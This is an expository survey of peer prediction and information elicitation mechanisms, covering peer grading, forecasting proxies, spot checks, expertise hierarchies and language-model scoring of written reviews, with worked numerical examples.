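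Kong also proves that expected payments can rank graders by quality, defined as the squared determinant between a grader's reports and the true answers. If graders' errors are independent given the truth, the expected payment from each pairing is proportional to the product of the two graders' qualities. Two graders on their own would therefore earn the same amount. With a third informative grader, the difference between Ann's and Bob's expected payments is proportional to the difference in their qualities, so the better one earns more on average.

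With few tasks, a grader's score depends heavily on luck, which the average doesn't show. Suppose graders are scored on four balanced pass/fail tasks against a peer who is right 70% of the time. A grader who is right 90% of the time earns nothing in about 92% of cases, compared with about 94% for one who is right 60% of the time.

Kong's guarantees assume that a grader treats each task separately and applies the same strategy to all of them. Students who see several essays together may instead let one grade influence another, for example to avoid failing everyone. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that honesty remains an equilibrium when graders can choose all their reports together, but it is no longer a dominant strategy and may not earn the most. If two graders ignore four essays and both write pass, fail, pass, fail, the determinant for each batch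 of two essays is 1, so they always earn 1. Two honest graders who always see the same thing earn only 0.25 on average if passes and fails are equally likely, because they earn nothing whenever either batch contains two passes or two fails. Kong gives each grader the tasks in an independent random order, which prevents this strategy unless the graders can coordinate on something other than position.

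### How many tasks a ranking takes

An incentive can work on expected payments, but a ranking has to use the payments people actually receive. In the balanced example, the 90% and 60% graders expect to earn 0.16 and 0.04 per task under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Suppose the operator estimates chance agreement from a single pair of unrelated grades for each task. The payment on one task is then 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.474 for the better grader and 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.25 = 0.498 for the weaker one. The difference in average payments reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% standard, when the number of tasks is

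1.96² × (0.474 + 0.498) / 0.12² ≈ 260

This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. It assumes that tasks are independent, that each grader has a separate peer, and that actual agreement is independent of the estimate of chance agreement.

A student who grades four essays for each of ten assignments completes only 40 tasks. After 40 tasks, there is about a 78% chance that the better grader would have earned more. With an answer key, about 14 tasks would be enough to reach the 95% standard.

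The operator can reduce the requirement from 260 to about 126 either by averaging the estimate of chance agreement over many tasks or by counting raw agreement without subtracting chance agreement. The difference between these two graders is 0.12 with or without the subtraction. Subtracting chance agreement protects the operator against people who give every essay the same grade, but it doesn't help him rank honest graders in this example, and a noisy estimate makes the ranking worse.

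### Measurement integrity

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) examined how reliably a mechanism's peer payments reflect the quality of people's reports, a property called measurement integrity. This matters for fairness because a student who deserves a B won't accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F as equivalent.

Burrell and Schoenebeck first simulated classes of 500 students with up to 15 assignments. Each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort, and some were systematically strict or lenient. They measured grading quality by the squared distance between a student's grades and the true ones. They then tested whether each mechanism's payments could separate the better half of graders from the worse half, sort graders into five classes, and rank them individually.

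The simplest method scores each student by how close her grades are to the average grade each submission received. With enough assignments, these scores had a nearly perfect linear relationship with the students' actual grading errors. Most of the mechanisms designed to encourage honesty ranked graders less accurately than giving them one point when their grades matched.

The exceptions were two mechanisms that used a statistical model of grading. Like Correlated Agreement, they reward pairs of grades that occur together more often on the same submission than on different ones, but their scores also depend on how much more often. The model estimates each student's strictness and reliability, so the operator doesn't have to learn the frequency of every pair of grades from a few reports. One of the two mechanisms occasionally gave very low scores, which hardly affected the ranking but would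 distort marks based on the size of the scores.

Burrell and Schoenebeck left Kong's mechanism out of the main comparison because it would have given everyone a score of zero without major changes to the setting. With 11 possible grades, the table of counts has 11 rows, and a student who grades four submissions fills at most four of them. The empty rows make the table's determinant zero, and therefore the score as well.

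They repeated the tests with more than 10,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

| Semester | Students | Submissions | Peer grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 94 | 758 | 4,080 |
| Fall 2017 | 86 | 577 | 3,102 |
| Spring 2019 | 49 | 313 | 1,586 |
| Fall 2019 | 65 | 389 | 2,089 |

The results were noisier, but the same five methods did best on average: closeness to the average grade (with and without the statistical model), the two model-based mechanisms, and payment for identical grades. The model-based mechanisms did especially well at the start of the course, when there was little data.

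The real data are an imperfect test of methods based on agreement, because Burrell and Schoenebeck treated the submissions' final grades as the true ones, and an algorithm had partly calculated those grades from the peer grades. A student who agreed with her classmates could therefore look accurate partly because their grades had helped determine the final grade. The simulations don't have this problem, because their true grades are known and independent of the graders.

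### The cost of resisting manipulation

The best methods for ranking honest graders were also the easiest to manipulate. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 100 students in which between 10 and 90 used a particular strategy, and recorded how many places in the ranking one more student would gain by adopting it. One strategy, hedging, was to report a grade halfway between the student's own impression and the class average. This reliably improved the student's rank when graders were scored on closeness to the average grade. Giving everyone a 10 also worked well under most methods once many others did it.

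The model-based mechanism that pays according to the logarithm of how much more often two grades occur together than chance would predict gave almost no reward for any manipulation strategy tested. It ranked graders less accurately than closeness to the average did, but more accurately than most of the other mechanisms. In the real data, the model-based mechanisms again resisted manipulation well. The peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare grade than on a common one, also resisted it well, but ranked simulated graders poorly.

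Hedging is a form of dishonesty that an instructor would not always want to prevent. In the simulation, the errors in students' first impressions vary about as much as the true grades do, so a student who moves her report halfway towards the class average roughly halves her expected squared error. A payment for accuracy should reward that. The instructor would still do better with honest impressions, because he could combine several of them and adjust towards the class average only once.

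Burrell and Schoenebeck also tried several new mechanisms, but none did much better on both counts. They expect the trade-off to remain in other settings, although data are less scarce where people complete hundreds of tasks. The yes/no example shows one source of the trade-off, since the subtraction that makes constant answers unprofitable also adds noise.

Poor rankings don't necessarily mean that the rewards fail to motivate people. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Students who earned extra credit through an early form of the peer truth serum graded quizzes more accurately than students under simpler reward schemes. It's unclear from this result whether they worked harder or just reported more honestly.

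### Ranking items instead of grading them

Some of these difficulties disappear if people compare items instead of grading them. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pay people for ranking essays, conference papers or chatbot answers. A reviewer gains a point for each pair of items that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they order differently. If Ann ranks three essays X, Y, Z and Bob ranks them Y, X, Z, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns one point.

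This rewards plain agreement, which would have pushed the disappointed buyer in the peer prediction example to report a good experience. But a reviewer who knows nothing about two essays beforehand has no usual answer to give, because each is equally likely to be better. Suppose she reads both and is 60% sure that X is better, and her peer is right about such pairs 70% of the time. He will put X first with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so she is most likely to agree with him if she honestly puts X first too.

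The general assumption is that the items are interchangeable before anyone sees them and that each reviewer's impressions are more likely to put two items in the right order than the wrong one. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy this assumption. It allows some reviewers to be more accurate than others. It also allows reviewers to have detailed impressions but report only a ranking, which avoids the earlier objection by Frongillo, Kash and Monroe that real people observe more than the options on a form can express.

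Chen and colleagues prove that, if the other reviewers are honest, an honest reviewer has at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any given score. This property, called stochastic dominance, is stronger than maximising the average score. It matters to a student who only cares about getting an A or a crowd worker who needs a minimum score to be hired again. The proof turns a dishonest ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and shows that no swap lowers the chance of reaching the target.

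The guarantee covers one person's choice when everyone else is honest. If all reviewers agree to list the items in the order they received them, they get the maximum score. The operator can prevent this by shuffling the items separately for each reviewer. Honesty then earns the highest score of any strategy that doesn't depend on the items' labels, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings. Reviewers could still coordinate on something easy to observe, such as the authors' institutions.

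In simulations with 25 reviewers, Chen and colleagues measured how much a reviewer's payment changed when her reviews became slightly noisier, relative to how much it varied by chance. As the number of items grew, their payment was more sensitive by this measure than every alternative they tested, including Kong's. This suggests that stochastic dominance need not make a payment insensitive to quality, although earlier work on grades and categories had found a substantial loss of sensitivity.

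Another test used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. As more random swaps scrambled one person's ranking, her average payment fell. Since there is no correct ranking of sushi, this test shows that the payment detects random changes, not that it finds the people with the best judgment. Someone with unusual tastes would earn little even if she reported them carefully.

### Correcting for an unreliable peer

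Forecasting allows a better test, because the outcome eventually shows which forecasters were accurate. Before then, the operator can score a forecast against another person's yes/no judgment, but treating that judgment as the outcome encourages people to hedge. A forecaster who is certain that an event will happen does best to report 0.7 if her peer is right 70% of the time.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this distortion by adjusting the score for the peer's error rates. Let e₁ be the probability that the peer says no when the event happens, and e₀ the probability that he says yes when it doesn't. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the ordinary scores of forecast *p* for an event that does or doesn't happen, the corrected scores are:

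peer says yes: [(1 − e₀) S(p, 1) − e₁ S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

peer says no: [(1 − e₁) S(p, 0) − e₀ S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the ordinary score is one minus the squared error, and a forecaster reports 0.8 for an event that happens. Scored against the true outcome, she would get 0.96. If her peer is wrong 30% of the time, whether or not the event happens, her corrected score is 1.41 when he says yes and −0.09 when he says no. Her average score is 0.7 × 1.41 − 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.96, the same as with the true outcome. This surrogate score therefore ranks forecasters correctly on average and keeps the incentives of the original rule.

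The correction makes the scores noisier, and it works only if the operator uses the peer's true error rates. If the peer is wrong 40% of the time and the operator assumes 30%, a forecaster who is certain an event will happen gets the best expected score by reporting 0.75 instead of 1. Like the product formula, the correction fails if the peer and the forecaster share a source of error.

Liu and Chen estimate the error rates from the reports. The method requires many tasks, three people on each, and one piece of outside knowledge, such as whether most of the events will happen. Without that knowledge, the data would fit equally well if everyone's answers were reversed. Cultural consensus theory has the same ambiguity.

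In seven datasets of human judgments, Liu and Chen found that their scores ranked reports similarly to scores based on the true answers. The scores also approximated participants' actual accuracy well in data from a large forecasting competition. Liu, Wang and Chen later compared surrogate scores with other peer scores as measures of forecast quality. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that those experiments showed little difference between the peer mechanisms, so they offer little guidance on which one to choose.

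### Scoring against other forecasts

A probability derived from other people's forecasts can also stand in for the outcome. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) score each forecast by its squared distance from such a proxy, for example an adjusted average of the crowd's forecasts. These scores rank forecasters correctly on average if the proxy is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average given what the forecasters know.

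Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. One forecaster always says 0.9 and another always says 0.6. Their average squared errors against the outcomes are 0.17 and 0.20. If the proxy is 0.7 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half, their average squared distances from it are 0.02 and 0.05. The difference is 0.03 in both cases, but the proxy varies much less than the outcomes. Telling the two forecasters apart by the same 95% standard as before therefore takes only about 15 proxy scores, compared with about 250 outcomes, assuming the questions are independent.

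Proxy scores can be useful even when the outcomes will soon be known. Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that they could perform comparably to outcome-based scores when there were few questions. But if the crowd is consistently too cautious and the proxy is always 0.65, the forecaster who says 0.6 scores better than the more accurate one, and adding questions makes this wrong ranking more certain.

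Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer scores to identify the better forecasters and gave their forecasts more weight in the group's forecast. Across 14 datasets, the group forecasts were more accurate than those from a range of existing methods. This is good evidence that peer scores carry information about skill when no track record exists. It is weaker evidence that they rate any one forecaster accurately, since a group's forecast can improve even if the method misjudges some of its members.

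*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another capable group they can't communicate with. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its own best estimate is a natural prediction of the other's forecast. On questions whose answers later became known, people with this incentive were about as accurate as people rewarded by a proper scoring rule. The paper also applies the method to how policies affect COVID-19 deaths, where nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternatives.

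As with the Africa question, a forecaster earns more by reporting what she expects the other group to say when she knows something they don't. Her score then measures only how well she understands the other group.

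## Paying for information that less informed people lack

Students who grade essays face the same temptation as those forecasters. They can notice an essay's length or grammar almost immediately, while judging its quality takes time, and their classmates will probably notice the same things. Many graders can therefore agree on these features even though they were asked to judge quality.

Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the problem with an example in which half of the essays are good and half are bad. Of the good ones, 80% are well written, compared with 20% of the bad ones. Half of the essays are long, regardless of their quality or writing. A grader always gets the length right, judges the writing correctly 90% of the time and judges the quality correctly 70% of the time.

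Two graders who both report on quality therefore agree on 58% of essays. They agree on 82% if both report on the writing and 100% if both report on length. They would agree on 50% by chance in each case, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance gives a grader 0.08 points per essay for quality, 0.32 for writing and 0.50 for length.

In this example, a grader gains by reporting on the writing even if her peer honestly reports on quality. Her opinion of the writing matches his opinion of the quality on 59.6% of essays, so reporting it earns her 0.096 points instead of 0.08.

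### Why cheap signals are hard to exclude

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that the problem is not limited to one payment formula. In their model, each grader can obtain a high-quality signal, which depends on the essay's true quality and takes effort to get, and a low-quality signal, which takes no effort. In the simplest case, the low-quality signal is the same for every grader and unrelated to quality, like essay length in the example.

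Dasgupta and Ghosh guarantee that no equilibrium pays more than honest work, assuming that graders have only one signal per essay. Gao and colleagues show that once graders have two signals, no universal mechanism can keep this guarantee in every case. A universal mechanism works for any group of three or more people without requiring the operator to know how their signals are distributed.

The proof assumes that the mechanism can elicit two kinds of signal, and that graders earn at least as much when they all report the first kind as when they all report the second. Nothing in the reports shows which kind the operator wants. If he wants the second, graders still lose nothing by all reporting the first.

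Effort makes the problem worse. Suppose graders' opinions of handwriting had exactly the same pattern of agreement as their opinions of quality. Graders would earn the same payment for reporting either, but only judging quality takes effort, so every grader would prefer that they all report on handwriting.

The theorems show only that every such mechanism fails in some circumstances. Honest grading can still be the most profitable choice if graders agree much more about quality than about any features that take little effort to judge. But the operator needs evidence other than the graders' reports to know whether this is the case.

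According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), participants in the *Trick or Treat* experiment, a simple game, quickly began to coordinate on untruthful equilibria that paid more. People who had no incentive to be truthful answered more honestly. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment doesn't show how much stronger the temptation to lie becomes when honest work takes effort.

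### Checking a few essays instead

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. A teaching assistant grades a random selection of the essays. The operator pays students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and pays a fixed amount for the rest.

Suppose length is the only signal students can use with little effort, and the assistant judges quality correctly 90% of the time. The operator pays $10 per point, and careful grading takes effort worth $0.40 per essay. On a checked essay, a careful student earns 0.16 points on average, or $1.60, while a student who bases her reports on length earns zero on average. If the operator checks 25% of the essays, the careful student gains an average of 0.25 × $1.60 = $0.40 per essay, which equals the value of her effort. If the operator checks more than 25%, careful and honest grading is her best choice whatever the other students do.

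Suppose the operator pays students for agreeing with each other instead of paying a fixed amount. Students who all base their reports on length earn $5 for each unchecked essay, while honest students earn $0.80. To make honesty at least as profitable for the group, the operator has to check about 79% of the essays, more than three times as many as with the fixed amount.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any universal peer prediction mechanism they know of to spot checks never lowers the number of checks needed. This is because spot checks only need to give one student at a time a reason to abandon the low-effort signal, whereas peer payments reward the whole group for staying with it. The paper also reports that a grading system with spot checks and fixed payments worked well in a large class over three years.

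A later comparison was more favourable to peer payments. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers per item and four possible labels. They calculated how much an operator would have to pay for a given level of effort, and what share of the items would have to be checked for spot checks to do equally well. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, simple payment for agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, while Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%.

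Xu and colleagues present this as a refutation, or at least a qualification, of the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. However, their simulated workers report honestly, and those who make no effort guess at random, so they have no easily observed signal to agree on. The two results are compatible because peer payments can replace many checks if careless people guess independently, but not if they can all look at the same irrelevant feature.

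Spot checks don't discourage students from reporting a signal that takes little effort to get and predicts quality well. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, an opinion about the writing is a better guide to quality than one careful opinion about the quality itself. A student who reported on the writing would therefore expect $1.92 on a checked essay instead of $1.60, and would save effort. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a student who knows she will be checked finds careful grading worth the effort.

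Spot checks also need someone to do the checking. A teacher with assistants can easily arrange this, but Kong and Schoenebeck point out that checking may be impossible when opinions are subjective or people's experiences differ, as they do at a restaurant.

### Experts who know what others will say

Kong and Schoenebeck look for a way to distinguish cheap signals from expensive ones without any checks. They assume that people with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what people with less will say. A careful grader can tell what a student who only glanced at the grammar would write, and those who know that Maine is closest to Africa also know that most people answer Florida. The reverse isn't true, and this difference shows which information is harder to get. (Researchers also use the assumption without payments, to order the answers to a single open question.)

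In the formal model, people judge a task by one of several methods, such as measuring an essay's length, assessing its writing, or assessing its quality. One method is at a higher level than another if performing it requires performing the other too. A grader who assesses quality therefore learns about the length and writing with no extra effort. In this section, expertise means the level a person can reach with reasonable effort. Two people may both be able to judge quality, but one may need twice as much effort.

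Two methods can be unrelated, with neither including the other, so the methods don't have to form a single ranking. People who use the same method on the same item can receive different signals, but each of them has the same chance of receiving any given signal.

### The payment rule

Graders have little incentive to judge quality under the obvious first scheme, which asks them to report everything they noticed and pays each one for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. In the essay example, a grader who judges length, writing and quality has 0.9305 units of mutual information with a peer who does the same. A grader who judges only length and writing avoids most of the work but still has 0.9190 units, almost 99% as much, so she is paid nearly the same.

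Kong and Schoenebeck therefore divide the payment by level. At each level, they pay a grader only for what her reports say about the peer's signal beyond what the peer's own lower-level signals already reveal:

payment = Σ αₘ × I(her reports; peer's signal at level *m* | peer's signals at all lower levels)

The bar means "given". This conditional mutual information measures how informative her reports are about the peer's signal among essays on which the peer's lower signals are the same. The operator chooses a weight αₘ for each level.

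| What the grader judges | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length only | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |

In the quality column, the careful grader contributes 2.8 times as much as the one who judged only length and writing. The second grader still contributes something because her opinion corrects some of the peer's errors about the writing, and better knowledge of the writing helps to predict the quality.

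The amounts in this column are tiny, so the weight has to be large. In the example, ten graders include two who find the work easy. They need 1 unit of effort to judge length, 2 to judge writing as well and 5 to judge all three. The other eight need 1, 4 and 10. The cheapest scheme Kong and Schoenebeck calculate gives quality a weight of 423.86, writing a weight of 0.56 and length a weight just above zero. A careful grader then expects

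423.86 × 0.0115 + 0.56 × 0.2259 ≈ 5.0

which just covers her effort. If she judged only length and writing, she would expect 1.86, less than the 2 units of effort it takes. For the other eight graders, neither writing nor quality is worth the trouble. The operator pays about 10 in total and gets two careful opinions on the essay.

The rule needs at least two experts at the top level, because a lone expert can't earn anything there if nobody else reports a signal for hers to predict. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore require weights high enough to make the top level worthwhile for at least two people. This fits Waggoner and Chen's proof that no payment rule can always reward an expert whose knowledge nobody else can corroborate.

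The operator doesn't know the probabilities that the formula requires. Kong and Schoenebeck offer three ways to estimate the payment from actual reports, for different numbers of tasks and different amounts of prior knowledge.

### Known levels and few tasks

In the first version, the operator knows which methods people use and how those methods are ordered. Each grader receives at least two essays, states which method she used on each and reports the result it gave. She can also report her results, or guesses, for other methods.

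The operator then applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment separately at each level. To pay for quality, he uses only essays that peers described as equally long and equally well written, and estimates chance agreement from the same essays. The average payment measures conditional information, and he doesn't need to know any probabilities.

Restricting the comparison this way is enough to reverse the incentive in the essay example. The table shows the average points per essay that a grader earns at the quality level, assuming honest peers and before the operator applies the weight.

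| What she reports as quality | All essays together | Only essays with the same length and writing signals |
|---|---|---|
| Her opinion of the quality | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| Her opinion of the writing | 0.096 | 0.035 |

If she noticed only good writing, that no longer helps much, because every essay in the comparison got the same mark for writing.

The guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- The tasks look alike before anyone examines them.
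- Each possible signal at a level makes the same signal more likely for a peer and every other signal less likely, including among tasks with the same lower signals.
- Someone who knows her own signal at one level learns nothing more about a peer's signal at that level from her other signals.
- The best guess that people can make about a level they haven't reached is positively related to the actual signal.

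Under the first three assumptions, a grader does best to report her signals honestly if the others report honestly or leave out some of their lower signals. If the last assumption also holds and the weights are high enough, there is an equilibrium in which each grader chooses the level that gives her the best return on her effort. Graders who find the work easy choose the top level, and the rest choose lower ones. Alternating between careful and careless grading while claiming to be careful throughout is no better than always choosing one level.

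The essay example doesn't quite satisfy the third assumption. If it did, the two upper values in the writing column of the payment table would be equal, but they are 0.2259 and 0.2218. An opinion about quality therefore helps slightly to predict how a peer will judge the writing. Honest reporting is still the best choice with these numbers, although the theorem doesn't apply.

Even with few tasks, this version's payments are correct on average, but individual payments can be very uneven. A grader with only two essays usually earns nothing for quality, because the operator can compare the essays only if they match in both length and writing.

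### Learning the order of expertise

In the second version, the operator doesn't know the methods or their order. Each person judges many tasks, using one method for all of them. She submits her own list of answers and can add lists of what people using other methods would have answered. For example, a careful grader might submit her opinions on quality and what someone who looked only at the writing would say. She can call the methods whatever she likes, because the operator ignores the names.

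He works out the order as follows:

1. Calculate the mutual information between every pair of lists.
2. Put lists in the same group if every pair of them shares more information than a fixed cut-off.
3. Rank one group above another if somebody's own answers are in the first and a list she added is in the second.
4. Treat the answers in the highest group, or groups, as the most valuable.

The experts are the people whose own answers are in the highest group. This method can identify a minority that knows more than the majority, because a group's position doesn't depend on its size. The operator leaves out each grader's reports when calculating the levels used for her payment, so that she can't manipulate them.

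With enough tasks, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, even if the operator forms the wrong groups. He may then pay a grader for information about the wrong thing, but she can't increase that information by distorting her answers. Getting the right order also requires people to choose sensible levels of effort and report honestly, and the weights have to attract at least two people to each top level. Otherwise, a grader who submitted coin tosses as her own answers and added an accurate list about the writing would put the coin tosses above the writing.

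The order also requires that lists produced by the same method share more information than the cut-off, and that lists produced by different methods share less. Kong and Schoenebeck use the essay example to explain the payment rule and don't check whether it meets this condition, but the probabilities they give are enough to check it.

Two careful graders both consider an essay good with probability 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29, and both consider it bad equally often. Each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability 0.21. If their opinions were unrelated, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. The mutual information between two quality judgements is therefore

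0.58 ln(0.29/0.25) + 0.42 ln(0.21/0.25) = 0.0129

An opinion about the writing and another grader's opinion about the quality are both positive with probability 0.298 and both negative equally often. Each mixed combination has probability 0.202, so the mutual information is

0.596 ln(0.298/0.25) + 0.404 ln(0.202/0.25) = 0.0185

The condition fails because a quality judgement shares more information with a writing judgement than with another quality judgement, and no cut-off can fix this. With a cut-off below 0.0129, all the writing and quality lists fall into one group. With one above 0.0185, each careful grader's list is in its own group, so the operator can't see that the careful graders judged the same thing. In between, each quality list belongs with the writing lists but not with the other quality lists.

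This happens because one grader's opinion about quality is right only 70% of the time, whereas her opinion about the writing indicates the quality correctly 74% of the time. The condition would hold if careful graders were right about quality more than 74% of the time. Their opinions about quality are still worth collecting, because a majority of five is right 84% of the time. A majority based on the writing can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many graders take part.

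As in the example, the condition is likely to fail in the situations the method was designed for, because difficult judgements tend to be noisy and superficial ones reliable. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy, but the operator may no longer learn who the experts are.

Even when the condition holds, this version needs many tasks. Mutual information calculated from a small sample is too high on average, because the calculation counts coincidences as information. Suppose a grader reports the length of 100 essays correctly but tosses a coin for the writing and the quality. By a standard approximation, her reports will appear to carry about 0.06 units of information about quality, five times the true value for a careful grader. With a weight of 424, she would earn about 25, when a careful grader is supposed to earn 5. Careful graders benefit from the same error, so they still earn more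 on average, but the operator pays far more than he planned. He would need roughly 5,000 essays to reduce the error to a tenth of the careful grader's 0.0115.

### One question with forecasts

The third version works with a single question if the operator knows the levels. Each respondent reports her signals at her own level and below. As in the Bayesian truth serum, she also forecasts other people's reports. She predicts what others at her level will report, and can do the same for other levels. Someone who has looked up the answer to the Africa question could report Maine at the higher level and Florida at the lower one, with a forecast for each.

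Her payment has two parts. The first uses a proper scoring rule to score her forecasts against the signal another person reports at each level, which makes it best for her to forecast honestly. The second penalizes her if her forecasts differ from those of somebody who reported the same signals. This discourages her from misreporting her signals, since she would then be compared with people who have different beliefs.

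Unlike the other versions, this one requires a common prior. It also requires people to have the same beliefs about others if and only if they received the same signals. Under these assumptions, honesty is strictly the best choice if the others are honest. With suitable weights, there is again an equilibrium in which each person makes as much effort as is worthwhile for her.

It also gives less protection against signals that take little effort to observe, because the operator scores forecasts at the quality level without first subtracting what the writing reveals. In the essay example, under the logarithmic rule, a careful grader's forecast of another quality judgement scores 0.0267 more on average than a forecast based on no information. A grader who judged only length and writing gains 0.0185. The careful grader therefore gains about 1.4 times as much, compared with 2.8 times under the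 conditional payment, so more depends on the weights.

### Where the assumption fails

Experts don't always know what less informed people will say. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of careless graders who secretly agree to base their answers on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. A careful grader has no reason to report that letter as a lower-level signal, so the operator can't remove its influence. The method therefore protects the operator only against low-effort signals that experts anticipate.

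Some signals that take little effort to get are harmful for other reasons. For example, a student's name may influence a grader by suggesting the student's race or sex. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that an operator could treat such stereotypes as a lower level of information and pay only for what people add to them. They mention this only as a possible application, and it would work only if graders were able and willing to report what the stereotype predicts.

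They didn't test any of the three versions on people. They expect an experiment to need a carefully designed interface, since respondents must understand that they should report the superficial answer as well as their own. One simplification is to use two levels and give some graders only 15 seconds per essay. The operator could then pay the other graders for whatever they add to these quick opinions, which could also come from a computer program.

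### Crowds with different kinds of information

Kong and Schoenebeck's experts differ from other people in what they examine, but experts can also differ in how precisely they can express what they know. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) considers a crowd forecasting the weather. The experts have a precise measurement that gives them a probability of sun, while the others can say only whether sun is more likely than rain. The operator doesn't know who belongs to which group or how large the groups are.

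Asking everyone for a probability in a weather forecast forces non-experts to invent a number. If everyone must instead choose between sun and rain, the answers don't show whether an expert is 51% or 95% confident. A short list of answers can also distort incentives. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that mechanisms that make honesty the best choice for people with two possible signals generally fail when people's impressions vary continuously.

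Han and colleagues let respondents choose the form of their answer, so a non-expert may cheat by claiming a precise probability if precise answers pay more. One of their two mechanisms adjusts the payments for the different groups so that they can be combined, and the other pays for mutual information. Honesty is an equilibrium in both. A respondent can misreport without losing money only if her false report implies the same probability of sun as the true one, so the operator loses no information about the weather.

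The mechanisms are demanding because they require everyone, including the operator, to know the prior and how each group's signals are distributed. They also use "expert" in an unusual sense, to mean someone with finer information, which isn't necessarily more accurate. Han and colleagues note that a bad doctor may be less accurate than a good non-expert. The operator can therefore tell from the form of a person's answer how detailed her information is, but not how accurate it is.

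They tested the choice of formats with online workers who made predictions about the 2020 American presidential election, and found that it could improve accuracy. They tested the payment mechanisms on artificial data.

### An experiment with written reviews

The one larger test of paying only for what a report adds to superficial information was on written reviews. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a summary of the reviewed item, such as a scientific paper's abstract, in place of the lower levels. Reviewers don't have to report the superficial information, because the operator already has the text a lazy reviewer would take it from.

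A language model reads the abstract and one person's review, then estimates the probability of another person's review of the same paper. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of this probability. Repeating the abstract adds little to the score because the model already has that information. Identifying a gap in a proof raises the score if the other reviewer noticed it too. Before scoring, a language model rewrites and summarises both reviews to reduce the effect of shared vocabulary and style.

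Lu and colleagues prove that careful and honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's probabilities are accurate enough. They also show that if a lazy reviewer knows only what she can learn from the abstract, giving the model the abstract reduces the minimum difference in payment they can guarantee between careful and empty reviews, but not between careful and lazy ones. The lazy reviewer therefore loses the partial payment she would otherwise get for paraphrasing the abstract.

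They tested the scores on reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Replacing a human review with one written by GPT-4 lowered the expected score significantly, and using GPT-3.5 instead lowered it further. Scores that took the abstract into account penalised both kinds of machine-written review more heavily than scores that didn't, as one would expect if the abstract removes some of the reward for superficial comments.

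The test treats human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews as three levels of effort. It doesn't show that the scores can rank human reviewers by expertise, or that people would work harder if their pay depended on the scores. Both language models are several generations old, so the gap between them and human reviewers may not exist for current models. The score also depends on a second person having noticed the same thing, so the only reviewer to find a fatal error gets no credit for it.

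## Levels of reasoning recovered from a single open question

If better-informed people know what others will say, an operator can look for them without paying anybody by checking who predicts whose answers. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* to rank the answers to a single question. One of their test questions is a geometry puzzle. Circle A has a third the radius of circle B and rolls around it once, back to its starting point. How many times does A turn?

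The most common answer was 3, the ratio of the two circumferences, which 134 people gave. Only 16 people gave the correct answer, 4. (The centre of A travels along a circle with four times A's radius.) The method ranks 4 first, using the replies to two open questions:

1. What is your answer?
2. What do you think other people will answer?

The reply to the second question is just another answer, such as "3", whereas the surprisingly popular rule needs a list of options and an estimated percentage for each. In the circle puzzle, the operator could hardly write a good list without knowing which mistakes people make.

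Expertise here means a respondent's level in a hierarchy. One group ranks above another if its members can name the other group's answer but not vice versa. This definition doesn't depend on which answer is true, so researchers have to test separately whether the top group's answer is correct.

### Who foresees whom

Suppose 60% of respondents answer 3 and predict 3, 20% answer 4 and predict 3, and 20% answer 4 and predict 4. The answer-prediction matrix shows how common each combination is.

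| | Predicts 4 | Predicts 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Answers 3 | 0% | 60% |

A plurality vote picks the most common answer, 3. But half of those who answer 4 foresee the answer 3, and nobody who answers 3 foresees 4. Listing 4 first makes the matrix upper triangular, meaning it has only zeros below the diagonal. Listing 3 first would put 20% below the diagonal, so only the order with 4 on top gives this form.

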